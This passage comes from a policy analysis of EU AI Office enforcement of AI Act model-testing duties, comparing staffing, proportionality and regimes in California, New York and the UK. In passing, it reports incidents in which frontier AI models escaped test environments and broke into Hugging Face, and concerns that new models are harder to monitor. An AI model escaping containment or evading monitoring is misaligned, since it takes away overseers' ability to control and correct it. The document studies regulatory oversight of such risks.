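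By 9 October the Commission had formally demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent further questions in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

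Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would say only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

This gradual approach strengthens the Office's legal position, because a compliance check under Article 92 has to start with a request for information. If the Office now demands access to a model, it can point to two rounds of questions and explain what the answers left open. But the approach is slow. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was OpenAI's flagship, Sol, and OpenAI published the system card for Sol's successor a month before the October requests.

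The Office may also lack the legal power to act on these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and legal experts told Euronews in October that the exemption might apply. Stanciuc's account includes the opposite argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Proportionality would not settle this dispute, because even a light demand is unlawful if the Act doesn't cover the activity. EU judges also decide questions of legal power without deferring to the Commission. The exemption would be a weaker defence for a model that was already on sale when it escaped.

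The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is already testing leading models, but not under Article 92. It had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen. Anthropic had earlier offered the agency access to its Mythos model. Voluntary access is quick and avoids a legal dispute, but the company can refuse a test it dislikes.

### Can about 40 people judge the tests?

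Published counts of the Office's safety staff differ slightly. Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in late July, and three days later McNeil wrote that the Office was adding 38. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen gave official figures of more than 140 people for the whole Office and more than 40 for its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reported the reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

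All three figures are less than half the 100 people the chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted for the safety unit. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI policy non-profit Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

By a rough calculation, reading the evaluations of 30 models a year would occupy about eight of the unit's 40 people, on the assumptions used earlier for the cost of the regulator's time. METR's inquiry at Anthropic took about 27 weeks of staff time, so an inquiry of that depth into each of the 30 models would occupy another 18. The two tasks would take up almost two-thirds of the unit before anyone followed up an incident or checked whether a cheaper test would have done as well.

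A shortage of experts can lead officials to ask for too little or too much. If they can't compare two evaluations themselves, they may accept a developer's assurance that the lighter one is enough, or they may insist on the best-known heavy test because it is the safest to defend in public. Asking for too much could also lose them a court case. The Commission lost the microscope dispute because it lacked relevant expertise.

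In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access to the companies would not solve this problem by itself. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them. This would be a small burden for developers and would give officials much of what they need for the necessity step. For example, a company that records why it stopped after 100 hacking tasks can use that record as part of its argument that 400 were unnecessary.

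The Office also has an advantage over any developer because it can collect results from all of them. Researchers need scores from perhaps 20 models of different ability to show that a short test can replace a long one, and few companies have that many of their own. If the Office asked every developer for its scores on both versions of a test, it could make the comparison with little burden on anyone.

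Some help comes from outside the safety unit. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the Office's lead scientific adviser, whose work includes model testing. It also introduces a secure channel for whistleblowers. An engineer who reports that a company ran its tests carelessly can save the Office weeks of work without burdening honest developers. The scientific panel can supply expertise that the staff lack, but its members do not work for the Office full-time.

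### The case that the rules ask too much

Meta is the best-known company to reject the Code. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, called the burden on developers disproportionate.

Few leading developers have refused to sign the Code, as Meta did. Tech Policy Press lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it objected to the rest of the Code rather than the rules on testing.

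The critics' best evidence is the vagueness of the rules. Article 55 requires tests that reflect the "state of the art", and the Code calls for "appropriate" methods, access and resources. A company facing a fine of 3 percent of its turnover may run every test it can think of, because nobody has told it how much testing is enough. Even the less technical parts of the Code have needed interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the Code, is a legal study of a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It applies proportionality together with *effet utile*, the principle that courts should read a law so that it achieves its purpose, and ends with a checklist and a list of priorities.

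Guidance of this kind is the best answer to the complaint about vagueness. A similar document on evaluations would help developers more, provided it specified how much information is needed about each risk instead of which tests to run.

Vague rules can lead to too little testing as well as too much. A cautious company may read "state of the art" as requiring every possible test, while a company in a hurry may read it as whatever its competitors do. Since August, the Office has asked companies to explain their practices and has not publicly demanded any evaluation that a developer could call excessive. The critics could still turn out to be right later, but their case would be stronger if they named a particular test, its cost and a cheaper one that reveals as much. The EU courts expected roughly this of BASF Grenzach in the triclosan case.

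The cost argument is persuasive only for smaller developers, because the same evaluations take up a much larger share of their training budgets.

Industry has also asked for more time and more say over the standards. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies called for a two-year pause that would have covered general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed only the duties for high-risk systems. Since the hacking incidents, leading developers have been pushing for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. Developers know better than anyone which tests still work, so their help would make a standard more practical, but they should not set it alone because they also pay for the tests.

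### The case that the Office asks too little

Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve", as Tech Policy Press reported. In November, the non-profits The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA sent EU leaders an open letter, which Uuk summarises, calling on the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

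The Future of Life Institute, which publishes Uuk's newsletter and campaigned to bring general-purpose models under the Act, also favours stronger enforcement and more access for outsiders. Its best evidence is its own review of eight companies in late 2025, in which five described no methods for bringing out a model's full ability. The summer's incidents also support its position by showing that a promise to test carefully is not enough. Two leading companies that had signed the Code could not keep their models inside a test environment.

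The reply is that the Commission must be able to justify each step. If it had recalled a model in August, before asking how the escapes happened, a court might well have annulled the decision. The sequence in the open letter also lacks a step, because the Commission apparently can't order a company to run a better evaluation.

The AI Office can more easily justify checking developers' claims than punishing developers. Checking a reported score on 300 CyberGym tasks would cost about $600 and require only queries to the model. The Office could check a few randomly chosen claims each year, which would give developers a reason to make all their claims accurate.

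### Does proportionality weaken testing?

Campaigners have reason to worry that companies will use proportionality to avoid inconvenient tests. A developer can argue at every step that a lighter test would be enough, and it usually knows more about the tests than the officials it deals with. An official who lacks the expertise to object could accept a weak substitute, such as Anthropic's staff survey on automated research, as proportionate.

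The legal principle does not require this. The suitability step counts against weak tests, because a saturated quiz fails that step however little it costs to run. EU judges have also been lenient with authorities that suspect a serious danger, as the triclosan and antibiotics cases show. If a weaker test is accepted as proportionate, the reason is more likely to be an official's mistake than the principle.

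Such mistakes would be hard for outsiders to detect. The European Commission keeps its formal powers for cases that compliance dialogues can't settle. If an official agreed in one of these dialogues that a company could skip an uplift study, nobody outside would know. The Office could publish a short summary of each type of test it has accepted or rejected, giving its reasons but not naming the company. This would let campaigners check whether standards were slipping and show other developers what testing the Office considers sufficient.

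### The case for testing fewer developers

The chairs of the Code's safety chapter want a larger AI Office, but they wrote the duties for about 5 to 15 companies and fear that the 10^25 threshold will soon cover many more.

The Office's staffing supports them. If 200 models a year crossed the threshold and each took 12 weeks of staff time to review, as in the earlier estimate, the work would need about 53 officials, more than the safety unit has. Most of that time would go to models well behind the leading models and unlikely to be dangerous.

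A higher threshold would miss some dangerous models, such as one that a small company had trained heavily on virology, but the Commission can designate individual models below the threshold without testing everyone. It would have to notice those models first, so a short screening test for specialised abilities would still be useful. Raising the threshold and adding this test would meet the chairs' concern and the strongest part of the industry's complaint about cost, without giving up much safety.

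### California, New York and the UK

Disputes about proportionality matter less in these three places because none gives a regulator the same power to judge whether a developer's tests are good enough.

| | Who decides how much testing is enough | What the authorities can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The developer, subject to review by the AI Office | Demand information and access, impose fines, restrict a model |
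| California | The developer, in a published framework | Sue a company that breaks the law or its own framework |
| New York | The developer, in a published framework | Much the same, with a dedicated state office |
| UK | The developer and the AI Security Institute, by agreement | Test models that companies choose to share |

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results when they release a new model. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer can hardly call a test disproportionate when it chose the test itself, and a broken promise is fairly easy to prove. But a developer only has to run the tests it promises, even if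 that is just a quiz. The revenue limit also achieves much of what the Code's chairs want, but it leaves out small companies with dangerous models.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to apply from January 2027, takes a similar approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

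The UK has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute tests models before and after release under voluntary agreements, and has produced much of the public evidence on what hacking evaluations cost and reveal. Developers can decline a test they find too burdensome, so the institute has to persuade them that the results justify the effort. The AI Office can require a test, but it must be ready to explain to a judge why a lighter one would not have been enough.
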